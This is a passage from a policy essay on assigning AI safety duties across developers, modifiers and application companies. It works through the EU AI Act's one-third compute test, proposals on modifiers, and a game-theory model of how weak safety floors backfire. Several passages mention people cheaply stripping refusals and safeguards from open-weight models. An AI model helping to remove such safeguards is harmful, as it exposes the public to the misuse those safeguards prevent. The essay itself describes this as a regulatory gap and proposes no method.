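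Most of the responsibility for reducing bias in hiring tools should fall on the companies that fine-tune and use them. The company that fine-tunes a tool chooses the data that matters most, and the employer sees the tool's decisions. A developer could meet a duty to debias its model and still leave the finished tool almost as biased as before. The toxicity result is a reason to ask developers to disclose known biases, because a company whose changes to the data aren't working needs to know that the model may be the cause.

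Wrong patient records and false crisis reports don't call for a safety duty on upstream companies, because a better model wouldn't prevent them. The application company puts the components together and is usually the only one that can test them together, but it depends on its suppliers to say what they have supplied. If each company in the chain had been required to name the base model to its customers, Cursor's customers would have learned about Moonshot without an independent developer having to work it out.

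## When adapting a model should carry a developer's duties

If a law gives model developers and application companies different duties, regulators need a way to tell them apart. Anysphere, for example, built Composer 2 on Moonshot's model and sold it as its own, so the company could plausibly count as either.

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) covers modifiers, meaning anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise changes a foundation model that someone else developed. Modifiers are numerous. The Hugging Face platform alone hosted over 900,000 models by early 2025, many of which seem to be modified versions of others.

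A modifier can increase risk by weakening a model's safeguards or by making the model more capable, and can do either by accident. Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken safeguards, and a company that makes a model better at finding flaws in its own software also makes it better at finding flaws in other people's.

Modifying a finished model can improve it substantially at little cost. Williams and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Davidson and colleagues, in which most of the methods examined raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Confirmed cases of harm from modified models are still scarce, perhaps because it's hard to prove that a modification caused the harm.

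### Three ways to deal with modifiers

A government could put duties, such as testing the changed model or reporting incidents, directly on modifiers. A regulator could then act against a dangerous modification without waiting for the original developer. But many modifiers are individuals or start-ups that would struggle with the cost, and some would ignore the rules if they expected weak enforcement. Modifiers may also know too little about the underlying model to find the risks they have created.

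Alternatively, a government could require model developers to limit the risks of modification. Before release, a developer could test how changes might make its model dangerous and leave a safety margin for them. It could also vet customers who want to fine-tune the model, monitor what they do on its servers and cut off those who break the rules. Several developers already do some of this, and the law would have to cover only a few companies.

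No developer can predict every modification. A developer that fears penalties might ban harmless modifications or keep customers' conversations for longer than it should. Most controls on modification are also impractical for open-weight models, because the developer has no access to other people's copies. The regulator may also have no power over a modifier who gets round the controls.

The lightest option is to rely on voluntary guidance and tort law, under which people can sue for harm that someone wrongfully caused. Guidance needs no new legislation and lets a government test a rule before making it compulsory. Lawsuits can deal with risks that nobody foresaw. But people who modify models carelessly can ignore guidance, and a victim who sues has to prove that someone was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm, usually with much less information than the companies have.

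Williams and colleagues recommend combining these options in stages. Governments would issue guidance now and cover the risks of modification in any rules they make for developers. They would watch for harm from modified models before putting duties on modifiers. Waiting for evidence makes sense for most harms, but it's risky for biological weapons, where the first clear case could be a catastrophe.

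They also sketch who should have duties if that stage comes. The duties would fall only on those who modify a model that the law already regulates, and who either knowingly alter its safeguards in a significant way or have another reason to think the change could create an unacceptable risk. That reason might be a warning from the developer or a large gain in the model's ability in a dangerous field. These modifiers would have to register with a regulator and show that the risk was still acceptable or that they had contained it.

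This test is rightly based on how the modifier changed the model's safety. But it relies on modifiers to judge their own work, and a criminal who removes safeguards won't register. That failure to register could at least give the regulator grounds to act before anyone is hurt.

### The EU's one-third test

The EU's AI Act puts a developer's duties on a model's "provider". Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third as much computation as the original training as an indication of such a change.

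Suppose a company uses 10²² operations to fine-tune a model that its developer trained with 3 × 10²⁵. The share is

10²² / (3 × 10²⁵) ≈ 0.03%.

The company would have to use more than 10²⁵ operations, a thousand times as many, to cross the line.

The Commission uses a share instead of a fixed amount so that the test treats large and small models alike. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters *N* times the amount of training data *D*. If a modifier trains the same *N* parameters on a further amount of data *d*, the share is

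*Nd* / *ND* = *d* / *D*.

The test is therefore roughly whether the modifier used more than a third as much data as the developer. If the developer in the example trained on 15 trillion tokens, the company fine-tuned on about 5 billion.

Modifiers often don't know how much computation the developer used. If they can't estimate it either, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for the rest. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in the systemic-risk group. A developer's secrecy can therefore leave its customers with a stricter limit. For a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, a modifier who knows the figure can use 3 × 10²⁴ without becoming a provider, while one who can't even estimate it can use only about 3.3 × 10²², which is 90 times less.

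Once a modification crosses the threshold, the new provider of an ordinary model mainly has to document its own changes and the data it added. If the model has systemic risk, the new provider must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Commission's reason is that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk.

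The European Commission's *General FAQ* still gave the one-third figure in April 2026 and said that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances". The figure could change, since the Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of compute thresholds, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. On 2 August 2026, it gained the power to enforce the rules on models. Three weeks later, its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

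The main objection to the test is that cheap changes can be dangerous. Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025), who work in legal compliance, make this point in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, and the calculation above supports it. The share of data measures how much the modifier taught the model, not what the model learned. Removing most of the refusals from Zhipu's model cost $4,400 and almost certainly took far less than a third of the original training. The Commission could still call such a change significant, because the one-third figure is only an indication, but a company that relied on the FAQ would not expect it to.

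Lowering the computation cutoff would help only a little. Williams and colleagues suggest that it might start at 10% of the threshold at which models become regulated. If that threshold were 10²⁵ operations, the cutoff would be 10²⁴. That is a tenth of what the EU test allows in the example, but still a hundred times what the company used. They would treat heavy computation as only one of several signs of risk.

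### Substantial modification of high-risk systems

The AI Act has a separate test for products with high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants. Before selling such a product, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the product meets the Act's requirements. As Endal and colleagues explain, a "substantial modification" is a change that this assessment didn't foresee and that affects the product's compliance or its intended purpose. Anyone who makes such a change becomes the provider if the product is still high-risk afterwards. So does a company that puts its own name on a high-risk product, or that turns an ordinary product into a high-risk one.

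A company may become a provider under the EU AI Act by changing how an AI system is used, even if it does no training and the change takes little computation. For example, the Commission's draft guidance suggests that an employer's chatbot could be exempt from the high-risk rules if it writes job descriptions from a manager's list of qualifications, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). If the employer changes the chatbot's instructions so that it scores applicants, and mainly relies on the scores to choose among them, the use is high-risk and the employer may become a provider.

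If the original supplier marketed the chatbot for general use and didn't exclude high-risk uses, the draft guidance would treat the chatbot as high-risk from the start. Suppliers therefore have a strong reason to exclude hiring in their terms, which leaves the duties with any employer who uses the chatbot for hiring anyway.

The table applies the EU's two tests and Williams and colleagues' proposal to four changes. It assumes the law already regulates the original model, which took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train.

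| Change | Share of original computation | EU one-third test | EU test for high-risk systems | Williams and colleagues' proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company fine-tunes the model on medical notes | 0.03% | Not met | Depends on the product | Probably no duties |
| An employer instructs it to rank applicants | 0% | Not met | Can make the employer a provider | Probably no duties |
| A hobbyist knowingly removes its safeguards | Very small | Not met | Not met without a high-risk use | Duties apply |
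| A company continues its training with 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations | 40% | Met | Depends on the product | Duties apply if the company has reason to expect unacceptable risk |

The most worrying gap in the EU's approach is its treatment of hobbyists, because the high-risk test applies only once someone has chosen a high-risk use for the model. The test is also vague, and companies can't yet rely on it much. The technical standards for conformity assessments weren't ready when Endal and colleagues wrote in November 2025. The EU has since postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for safety components in regulated products.

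### Agents that gain abilities without training

A company can turn a model into an agent by connecting it to software that lets it search the web, run code or make payments. This may greatly increase what the model can do, but it takes no training, so the added training computation is zero percent of the original.

Endal and colleagues describe a Swiss company, Unique AI, that uses models from OpenAI and others to build agents for banks and insurers. It connects the models to documents and databases without altering the models themselves, and it excludes high-risk uses. After taking legal advice, it concluded that it wasn't a modifier and that the model developers kept the duties for the models. That reading of the rules is reasonable, but it means that the company that gives an agent its new abilities has no developer's duties for them.

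The EU relies on the developer instead. The European Commission's service desk explains that the AI Act has no separate category for agents, but a model's autonomy and use of tools can count towards classifying it as a systemic risk. The developer of such a model must consider how people might use it in agents. This should work for common tools like web browsers, but it works less well if a customer connects the agent to something the developer never thought of, such as a hospital's system for ordering blood tests.

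An agent's risk can change without anyone modifying it. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran an office vending machine. An improved version did much better than the original in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. The customers had changed, and no test for modification would have detected that.

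Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act rests on three assumptions that fit agents poorly: a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, its risks then stay fairly stable, and each organisation has a distinct role. A duty to monitor agents in use may therefore matter more than who counts as the developer. The organisation running the agent would have to do much of that monitoring, since it can see what the agent is doing.

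### Models changed by many hands

Open-weight models can pass through several companies before they reach a user. Suppose five unrelated companies modify the same model in turn, each using 20% as much computation as the original training. Together they double the total computation used to train the model, but if each company applies the one-third test only to its own work, none becomes a provider.

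Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that companies can also adapt a model in parallel, and that nobody in such a chain fully understands the result. Their research, which Microsoft funded, covers regulated users of AI such as banks. They would hold the bank mainly responsible for any harm but give the other companies a share of the responsibility based on their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent it. This is fairer than blaming the bank for everything, but it's hard to apply if someone who modified the model is anonymous or has gone out of business.

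Better records would help whichever rule applies. If each modifier had to pass on a record of how much training it did and whether it changed the safeguards, the next company could add up the changes. But the EU's rules exempt developers of many open-source models, though not those with systemic risk, from having to give documentation to companies that build on their models. A company at the end of the chain may have no description of the original model.

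### Regulating the company instead

EU rules are fairly simple to apply to a company that owns the cloud, the model and the application, as Google does. A developer that puts its own model into its own product has the duties for both, and any further training it does counts as work on the same model. For models with systemic risk, the security duty also covers the physical infrastructure.

Williams and colleagues warn that if a law barred only developers from training on certain data, a developer could set up a subsidiary to do it. The Commission's guidelines partly close this loophole by treating work done on a developer's behalf as the developer's own. Williams and colleagues suggest going further and holding whoever has ultimate economic control responsible.

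*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argues for regulating AI at the level of the company. The law would identify the large companies developing the most advanced AI, for example by their spending on AI research, and regulate how they manage risk overall. Such a company would have the same duties whether it was training a model, testing it internally or turning it into an agent. Regulators would not have to decide whether each new version was a new model, and most application companies would have no duties under the law.

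One objection to a spending threshold is that small organisations can be dangerous too. No such threshold would cover a hobbyist who removes an open-weight model's safeguards. Spending is easier to check than a model's danger, but companies can split it among partners. OpenAI, for example, rents computing power from Microsoft, so a regulator would have to decide which company's spending the data centres count as.

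A large company also does many harmless things with AI, such as recommending films. Legislators would have to limit the duties to its dangerous activities, so they would still face some of the questions about models and uses that they had hoped to avoid. The approach also does little about biased hiring, since it doesn't cover ordinary employers.

Entity-based rules are therefore most useful for risks that only a few rich companies can create, such as losing control of an advanced model before its release. Regulators would need a second rule for people who strip the safeguards from open-weight models. Williams and colleagues' test could serve as that rule, because it applies to anyone who knowingly strips the safeguards from a regulated model, however small their budget.

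## How a rule on one layer changes behaviour at another

A duty on one company can change what the others do. If a law requires the company that makes the notes software to ensure its summaries are safe, the developer of the underlying model may spend less on safety, because the software company now has to make up the shortfall. In *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (PNAS, 2026), Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari work out when this leaves the finished product less safe than it would be with no rule.

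In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares a rule on applications alone to a food law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but requires nothing of their suppliers. The suppliers might relax their own checks, knowing that every restaurant will inspect the ingredients. If AI developers react the same way, advocates of regulating only the uses of AI can't assume that models will stay as safe as they are now.

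### The players and their payoffs

The paper analyses a game, in the mathematical sense of a situation where each player's best choice depends on what the others do. The players are a model developer and an application company. They move in a fixed order:

1. A regulator announces up to two safety floors, or minimum levels of safety. One applies to the developer's model and the other to the finished product, for which the application company is responsible.
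2. The developer raises safety from 0 to *b*₀, or stays out of the market.
3. The application company sees *b*₀ and raises safety to *b*₁, or stays out. It can't go below *b*₀.
4. Customers pay for the product. The developer gets a share *d* of the revenue and the application company gets the rest.

"Safety" here covers any investment that makes harm less likely or less severe, such as a filter or training that stops a model from producing dangerous outputs. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so each further improvement costs more than the last. In the simplest version, with all the cost and revenue parameters set to 1, a product with safety *b*₁ earns revenue of *b*₁. The payoffs are

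developer: *d*·*b*₁ − *b*₀²

application company: (1 − *d*)·*b*₁ − (*b*₁ − *b*₀)².

If either company stays out, there is no product and both earn nothing.

Suppose the companies always split the revenue equally, so *d* = ½. Solving the game starts with the last move, which the application company makes. As the company adds safety, its revenue rises at a rate of ½ and its cost rises at a rate of 2(*b*₁ − *b*₀). It keeps adding safety until the two rates are equal, at *b*₁ = *b*₀ + 0.25. Without a rule, it therefore adds 0.25 whatever the developer has done.

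The developer can predict this, so it expects a payoff of ½(*b*₀ + 0.25) − *b*₀². That is highest when *b*₀ is 0.25. The finished product therefore has a safety level of 0.5, and each company earns 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

### How a weak floor backfires

Now suppose the regulator sets a safety floor of 0.38 for the application company and none for the developer. The product already exceeds this floor, but the developer can now invest nothing and still count on a product with a safety level of 0.38. Its half of the revenue would then be 0.19, slightly more than the 0.1875 it earned before.

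The application company has to supply all the safety, at a cost of 0.38², or about 0.144. That leaves it with about 0.046, which is still better than leaving the market. It raises its own contribution by 0.13, but the developer cuts its contribution by 0.25, so the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.38.

Without the rule, this strategy would have failed. If the developer had invested nothing, the application company would have stopped at 0.25 and the developer would have earned only 0.125. The risk of a poor product gave the developer a reason to invest, and the floor reduces that risk.

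The same reasoning gives the whole range of floors that backfire. With a floor of *f*, the developer earns *f*/2 by investing nothing. A small investment would be wasted, because the application company would still stop at *f*. The developer prefers earning *f*/2 to its old payoff of 0.1875 if *f* is above 0.375. The application company earns *f*/2 − *f*², so it stays in the market as long as *f* is no more than 0.5. The old safety level was also 0.5, so safety falls only if *f* is below that. Floors between 0.375 and 0.5 therefore backfire, and lower ones change nothing.

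In the worst case, safety falls by about a quarter. The effect is smaller if the developer gets less of the revenue, because it then invests less even without a floor. For any developer share *d* up to a half, the range of floors that lead it to cut investment starts at 0.5 − *d*/4. A developer with a tenth of the revenue would cut its investment only for floors between 0.475 and 0.5, and safety would fall by at most 5%.

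*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a related problem from the economics of accident law. When several parties can each reduce a harm, a rule that leaves one of them with no exposure encourages that party to invest too little in prevention. Saying that a rule backfires is a stronger claim, because it means safety is lower than it would be without the rule.

### Why both companies can gain from stricter rules

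The table shows what happens under several combinations of floors, still with an equal split.

| Developer's floor | Product's floor | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Application company's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| None | 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.046 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| None | 1 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
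| 0.5 | None | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With floors of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the product, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they did without a rule. Each had added too little safety because it paid for its own improvements but split the resulting revenue equally with the other company. Together they earn the most when each adds 0.5. A company that owned both layers, as Google does, would keep all the revenue and choose those levels without a rule.

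Two separate companies can't reach this outcome through a promise alone. Suppose they agree on 0.5 and 1, and the developer invests its 0.5. The application company can then earn 0.3125 instead of 0.25 by stopping at 0.75. That leaves the developer with 0.125, which is less than it would have earned with no agreement. The developer expects this, so it never invests the 0.5. Laufer and colleagues compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice for itself leaves both worse off. The floors work as a commitment device, meaning they make each company's promise believable to the other.

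A contract might achieve the same result as a rule. The companies in the game can agree only on how to split the revenue, but real companies could also agree on a large penalty if the product's safety falls below 1. Laufer and colleagues accept that their result can be read as a weakness of simple revenue-sharing contracts, and they leave other kinds to future work. A court would have to measure safety to enforce such a contract, but a regulator would also have to measure it to enforce a rule. The argument for a rule therefore depends on facts that the game leaves out. For example, a developer may have too many small customers to negotiate safety terms with each of them.

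The table also shows that each company prefers a strict rule on the other. The developer does best when only the product has a floor, and that floor is 1. The developer then invests just enough to keep the application company in business, but the application company makes no profit. The application company does best when only the developer has a floor. Lawmakers should therefore expect companies at each layer to recommend regulating the other layer.

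Safety floors can backfire even when they cover both layers. With a floor of 0.1 for the developer and 0.4 for the product, the developer cuts its investment to the minimum and safety falls to 0.4, whereas a floor of 1 on the product alone raises safety to 1. Backfiring is a problem with weak floors, and Laufer and colleagues find that it never happens when only the developer has a floor.

### The general results

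Customers also pay for performance, such as how well a summary captures the consultation. In the full version of the game, each company chooses how much performance and how much safety to add. With the other cost parameters at 1, a company that adds *a* of performance and *b* of safety pays

*a*² + *b*² + 2*kab*.

The number *k* describes how the two affect each other's costs. It is negative if work on one makes the other cheaper, as when better medical data makes summaries both more useful and less likely to mention tests that were never done. It is positive if work on one makes the other more expensive, as when a more cautious model refuses requests that customers wanted it to answer.

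Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor on the application company backfires whenever *k* is low enough for both companies to invest in both performance and safety without a rule. If customers value the two equally, "low enough" means below 1. If they pay half as much for safety, it means below 0.5. The floor that backfires is just under the level of safety the product would have reached anyway. (The PNAS statement of the theorem puts it just under the developer's own contribution, which appears to be a misprint. In the worked example, a floor just under 0.25 would change nothing.)

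A second theorem says that a suitable pair of floors makes both companies better off and the product safer. The regulator sets the developer's floor slightly above what it would have contributed, by an amount *e*, and raises the product's floor by 2*e*, so that each company adds *e*. In the worked example, each company's payoff changes by

*e*/2 − *e*².

The gain is largest when *e* is 0.25, which gives the floors of 0.5 and 1. The gain disappears when *e* reaches 0.5, and above floors of 1 and 2 both companies would rather leave the market. This theorem also requires that *k* not be too negative. If performance and safety strongly support each other, the market may already reward both so well that requiring more safety doesn't raise the companies' profits.

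Performance can also make it easier for the developer to shift safety work onto its customer. If *k* is 0, each company in the example earns another 0.1875 from performance. The application company can spend that income on safety, so it stays in the market even if the developer adds no safety and the floor is as high as 0.75. Without performance, it would have left once the floor passed 0.5. The floors that reduce safety are still those between 0.375 and 0.5, but the application company now provides all the safety under some stricter floors too.

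Renegotiating the revenue split doesn't solve the problem either. Laufer and colleagues simulated 49,686 games in which the companies could choose a new split after hearing about the rule. They tried choosing the split to maximise the sum of the payoffs, their product, or the smaller of the two, and some floors backfired under all three methods. But those floors fell within a narrow range and reduced safety only modestly, while a wider range of floors made both companies better off.

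In another example, one developer serves healthcare, law and finance, and the regulator sets the same weak safety floor for applications in all three. The developer invests less in the model that all three industries share, and safety falls in every industry. Adding a safety floor for the developer prevents this and also improves the least safe of the three products.

### Do customers pay for safety?

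The game assumes that a safer product earns more. If customers paid nothing for safety, neither company would invest in it without a rule, so a floor could not lower it. For example, in the version with performance and *k* at 0, a floor of 0.4 on the application company would raise safety from 0 to 0.4. The company would pay for this out of its income from performance. The mutual gain would also disappear, because extra safety would only be a cost.

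Backfiring is therefore most plausible where buyers care about the harm. A hospital has good reason to pay more for notes software that doesn't invent blood tests. An employer may care less about qualified applicants whom a hiring tool rejects, and it may never find out about them. For harms to people who don't buy the product, even a weak rule on applications may be better than none.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) instead assumes in its game that safety problems cost the application companies money, while the developer has no liability and no direct loss of reputation. Both sides can still invest in safety to reduce those costs and increase their profits. A developer may therefore have a commercial reason to make its model safer even if the law never holds it responsible.

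### Can one company make up for another?

In the game, safety is a single number, and a unit of it from the application company is as good as a unit from the developer. This fits some faults. If the model invents a test result, the application company can add a check that catches it. It fits dangerous knowledge poorly, because an application company can't remove what a developer put into the model during pretraining. If the application company couldn't meet its floor without the developer's help, a developer that invested nothing would have no product to profit from. (Safety efforts can also combine in other ways, for example so that the weakest one determines the result.)

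The game also doesn't let the application company make the model less safe, although ordinary fine-tuning can weaken safeguards. The 2025 version of Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari's *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* mentions this problem in a footnote, especially for open-weight models, and suggests it for further study. If fine-tuning undoes part of the developer's safety work, the developer has less reason to do that work. A floor on the finished product would then have the extra benefit of making the application company repair the damage.

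The game's fixed order of moves is another simplification, because it gives the developer only one chance to invest. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes fine-tuning as a joint effort in which the developer supplies both the base model and the computing infrastructure that its customer uses to adapt it. A developer that stays involved could respond to a customer's safety problems after the sale.

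### Measuring and enforcing the floors

A regulator can avoid the backfiring range only if it knows how safe products would be without the rule. A cautious regulator might set the floor 10% below the usual safety level of current products, so that responsible companies had nothing to change. In the example, that floor would be 0.45, and safety would fall to 0.45 even though the rule was meant to protect current practice.

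Safety is harder to measure in reality, because no instrument can give a model a safety score of 0.5. A regulator can count tests or read documentation, but a company can produce plenty of both without making its product much safer. The developer's floor is especially hard to set, because the harm a model does depends partly on what the developer's customers build with it.

In this game, a weak floor backfires only if the developer expects the application company to comply, so its effect depends on enforcement. Under the 0.38 floor, the application company would earn about 0.017 more by breaking the rule and stopping at 0.25. If the developer expected that, it would have no reason to cut its own investment.

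The stricter pair of floors, 0.5 and 1, needs much stronger enforcement. Under these floors, the application company would gain 0.0625 by stopping at 0.75, and the developer would gain about 0.16 by cutting its contribution to 0.29 and leaving its customer to do the rest. The developer's expected penalty would have to exceed that gain, making it about ten times the penalty needed to hold the application company to the 0.38 floor. A legislature that adopted the stricter rules without paying for inspectors might not get the benefits.

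### More than one developer

An application company that can choose between developers can protect itself against free-riding by switching. With a floor of 0.38, it earns 0.046 if its developer invests nothing, but it would earn 0.1875 with one that still invested 0.25 for the same share of the revenue. The first developer would therefore lose the sale. Laufer and colleagues think healthy competition between developers could plausibly reduce backfiring for this reason.

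This defence works only if the application company can tell which model is safer and can practically switch to it. Switching one of DoorDash's models could take six months. The company also might not choose a safer model if developers compete mainly on price and performance, which they could.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* models several competing application companies that buy from a single developer. This is closer to many real markets than a game with one of each, but the paper discusses the case of several developers only briefly, in an appendix. Laufer and colleagues mostly study one developer and one application company, and list competition on both sides as an open question.

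### Evidence from real companies

Nobody has yet shown that an AI developer cut its safety spending because of a rule on its customers. Laufer and colleagues use no data on real companies, and they say AI safety regulation had few observable effects when they submitted the paper. They present their theorems as proof that such a rule can backfire under certain incentives. Their numbers don't estimate the effect of any actual law, and their game doesn't show whether a legislature should use liability, taxes or some other tool.

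They offer some comparisons from outside AI instead. In the 1990s, an American court held the internet service Prodigy liable for a user's post because it moderated its content, while another had cleared CompuServe because it didn't. Congress feared that companies would stop moderating, so in 1996 it passed Section 230, which shielded them from such liability. This shows that a badly designed rule can discourage precautions. But the courts penalised a company for taking precautions, whereas in the game a company drops its own because another company has to take them.

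Delivery work is a closer match. Journalists have documented fatal crashes involving Amazon's delivery contractors, and the strict financial and managerial policies that put pressure on those contractors. Amazon denies liability and says the contractors are responsible. In California, ride-hailing and delivery platforms spent record amounts on a successful 2020 ballot measure, Proposition 22, that gave drivers some minimum benefits but classified them as independent contractors. One study, which counted idle time and expenses, estimated that drivers could still earn well below the state's minimum wage.

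The platforms' support for Proposition 22 fits the prediction that an upstream company can profit from a weak floor, but this evidence is only suggestive, because the platforms also avoided the much larger cost of treating drivers as employees. None of these cases compares safety before and after a floor was introduced. A proper test would follow developers' safety spending as their customers came under a new rule, and compare it with spending by similar developers whose customers didn't.

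### Covering both layers with different floors

The best outcome in the example, a safety level of 1, requires a duty on both companies, with a higher floor for the product than for the model. If the regulator instead set a uniform floor of 0.5 for both, the application company would receive a model that already met the product's floor. Its duty would then require nothing more, and safety would stop at 0.75, exactly as if only the developer had a floor.

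The two companies contribute equally in the example only because their costs are equal. If safety cost the application company twice as much to add, the joint payoff would be highest when the developer added 0.5 and the application company added 0.25. The game therefore supports giving both companies a duty and setting each duty's strictness according to what that company can do. It has only two layers, so it can't show whether a chipmaker, a cloud provider or a hospital needs a floor as well.

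## Which layer can prevent a harm at least cost, and who should be liable

Tort law offers a way to compare companies so that each one's duty matches what it can do. It favours making the least-cost avoider liable, meaning the party that can prevent a given harm at the lowest total cost. Curl and Rozenshtein call this a useful starting point for the AI supply chain but warn that people will disagree about who the least-cost avoider is.

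The total has to include more than the price of a precaution. A filter that costs almost nothing is still a bad choice if it misses most of the harm or blocks thousands of useful answers. For each layer, a lawmaker can add up three amounts:

total cost = cost of prevention + harm that remains + benefits lost.

The duty then goes to the layer with the lowest total, unless doing nothing would cost even less.

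### Two invented examples

The table compares two cases, using invented figures in millions of dollars a year. In one, people seek help with weapons from 10,000 applications built on the same model. In the other, software that writes clinical notes records wrong doses.

| Harm | Who acts | Cost of prevention | Remaining harm | Lost benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons | Nobody | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
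| Help with weapons | Model developer | 2 | 10 | 1 | 13 |
| Help with weapons | Application companies | 50 | 40 | 0.2 | 90.2 |
| Dosing errors | Nobody | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Dosing errors | Model developer | 2 | 14 | 10 | 26 |
| Dosing errors | Application companies | 3 | 4 | 0.5 | 7.5 |

A developer that removes dangerous material from its training data does the work once for all 10,000 applications. If the application companies act instead, they spend $5,000 each, and a person refused by one application can keep trying others until they find one with a weak filter.

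The application company is better placed to prevent dosing errors, because it can compare each dose in the summary with the patient's record. The developer can't see the patient's prescription, so it can do little except make the model more hesitant about medicines, which makes the model less useful to everyone who asks about them. A duty on the developer would be worse here than no duty, because its total of 26 is more than the 20 of harm it was meant to reduce.

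The harm is often the hardest figure to estimate, especially for weapons, but the choice of layer may not depend on it. Let *H* be the harm if nobody acts, and suppose each precaution always prevents the same share of it as in the table. The total for weapons is 3 + 0.1*H* if the developer acts and 50.2 + 0.4*H* if the application companies do. The developer is cheaper whatever *H* is, so people who disagree about the size of the harm could still agree on who should prevent it. *H* only determines whether anyone should act, since the developer's precautions are worth their cost if *H* is above about 3.3.

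Lawmakers can also give duties to several layers at once. In the weapons example, adding a duty for application companies wouldn't help, because they would have to spend 50 to reduce the 10 of harm that remains after the developer's precautions. But a second duty can be worthwhile if it is cheap. Suppose the developer of the clinical model spent 0.1 on publishing how often the model gets doses wrong, and this helped application companies cut the remaining harm from 4 to 3. The total would fall from 7.5 to 6.6. With five layers, there are 31 possible combinations to compare, even before lawmakers decide what each duty should require.

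The calculation also counts a dollar of harm to a patient the same as a dollar of lost convenience for someone else. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that who should have prevented a harm is a separate, contested question. For deliberate misuse, they suggest placing responsibility on the user, who chose to do harm. That is reasonable if the law can reach the user, which it often can't in the weapons case.

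### Divided knowledge

Nobody in a real supply chain has all the figures for such a table. Curl and Rozenshtein give the example of a person who relies on plausible but false medical information from an AI system. The developer could have trained the model to be more careful, the application company could have added a warning, the platform that spread the answer could have labelled it, and the user could have checked it. It isn't obvious which would have cost least. Curl and Rozenshtein quote Price and Cohen's *Locating Liability for Medical AI* (2024), which concludes that neither the developer nor the hospital is "precisely in position to be the cheapest cost avoider".

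Part of the problem is that different companies know different things. Reed and colleagues explain that developers know their models' weaknesses but not how people will use them, while users know how they will use the models but not where the models are weak. The company in between adapts the model to the setting where harm occurs, but often has less technical skill than the developer. For example, the developer of the notes model may know that it misreads decimal points in long documents, while the hospital knows that its night staff read only the summaries, but neither would see the danger without knowing both facts.

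Companies withhold some of this knowledge for commercial reasons. They may also not know that they have created a risk, particularly if it arises only when their component interacts with another company's. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) calls the limit of what a company can see along the chain its "accountability horizon". A hospital may know who sold it the notes software but not who labelled the training data, and the labelling firm may not know that the hospital uses the software.

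Many of the 27 AI engineers interviewed for *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (Widder and Nafus, 2023) thought the questions in ethics guidelines were outside their power or responsibility, and expected people before or after them in the chain to deal with those questions. Engineers can overlook a harm simply because they work on one component and rarely see the finished product. This differs from strategic free-riding, in which a developer cuts its safety spending because its customer must make up the difference. Changing an employer's incentives may not help unless its engineers also learn what happens downstream.

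### Passing information along the chain

Article 25(4) of the EU's AI Act is meant to bring this knowledge together. It requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as a hiring tool, to have a written agreement with its component suppliers. The agreement must cover the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

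The article doesn't specify what information suppliers must share. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) suggests how to fill this gap. Schnurr wrote the paper for the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), in a series that received support or input from CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

Taken literally, the article seems to require a separate agreement with every supplier. Suppose 100 companies build hiring tools on the same agent platform, which uses models from five developers. If each company needed an agreement with the platform and all five developers, there would be 600 agreements. Schnurr would instead let information pass along the supply chain from one company to the next. Each company would have an agreement with the platform, and the platform would have one with each developer, for a total of 105 agreements.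 Companies also wouldn't have to sign agreements with suppliers they can't identify. For example, an agent might choose a web service while it is running, and the owner might never learn that the service had become part of a hiring tool.

Schnurr proposes that suppliers should sometimes volunteer information ("push") and sometimes provide it on request ("pull"). Push is useful for facts that a customer wouldn't know to ask about, such as an update that changes how a model reads decimal points, and pull is useful when a customer is investigating a particular mistake. Suppliers could publish general descriptions of their components, give test results to customers in confidence, and show details of security weaknesses only to a regulator or a trusted third party. The EU's AI Office could put these arrangements into voluntary template contracts.

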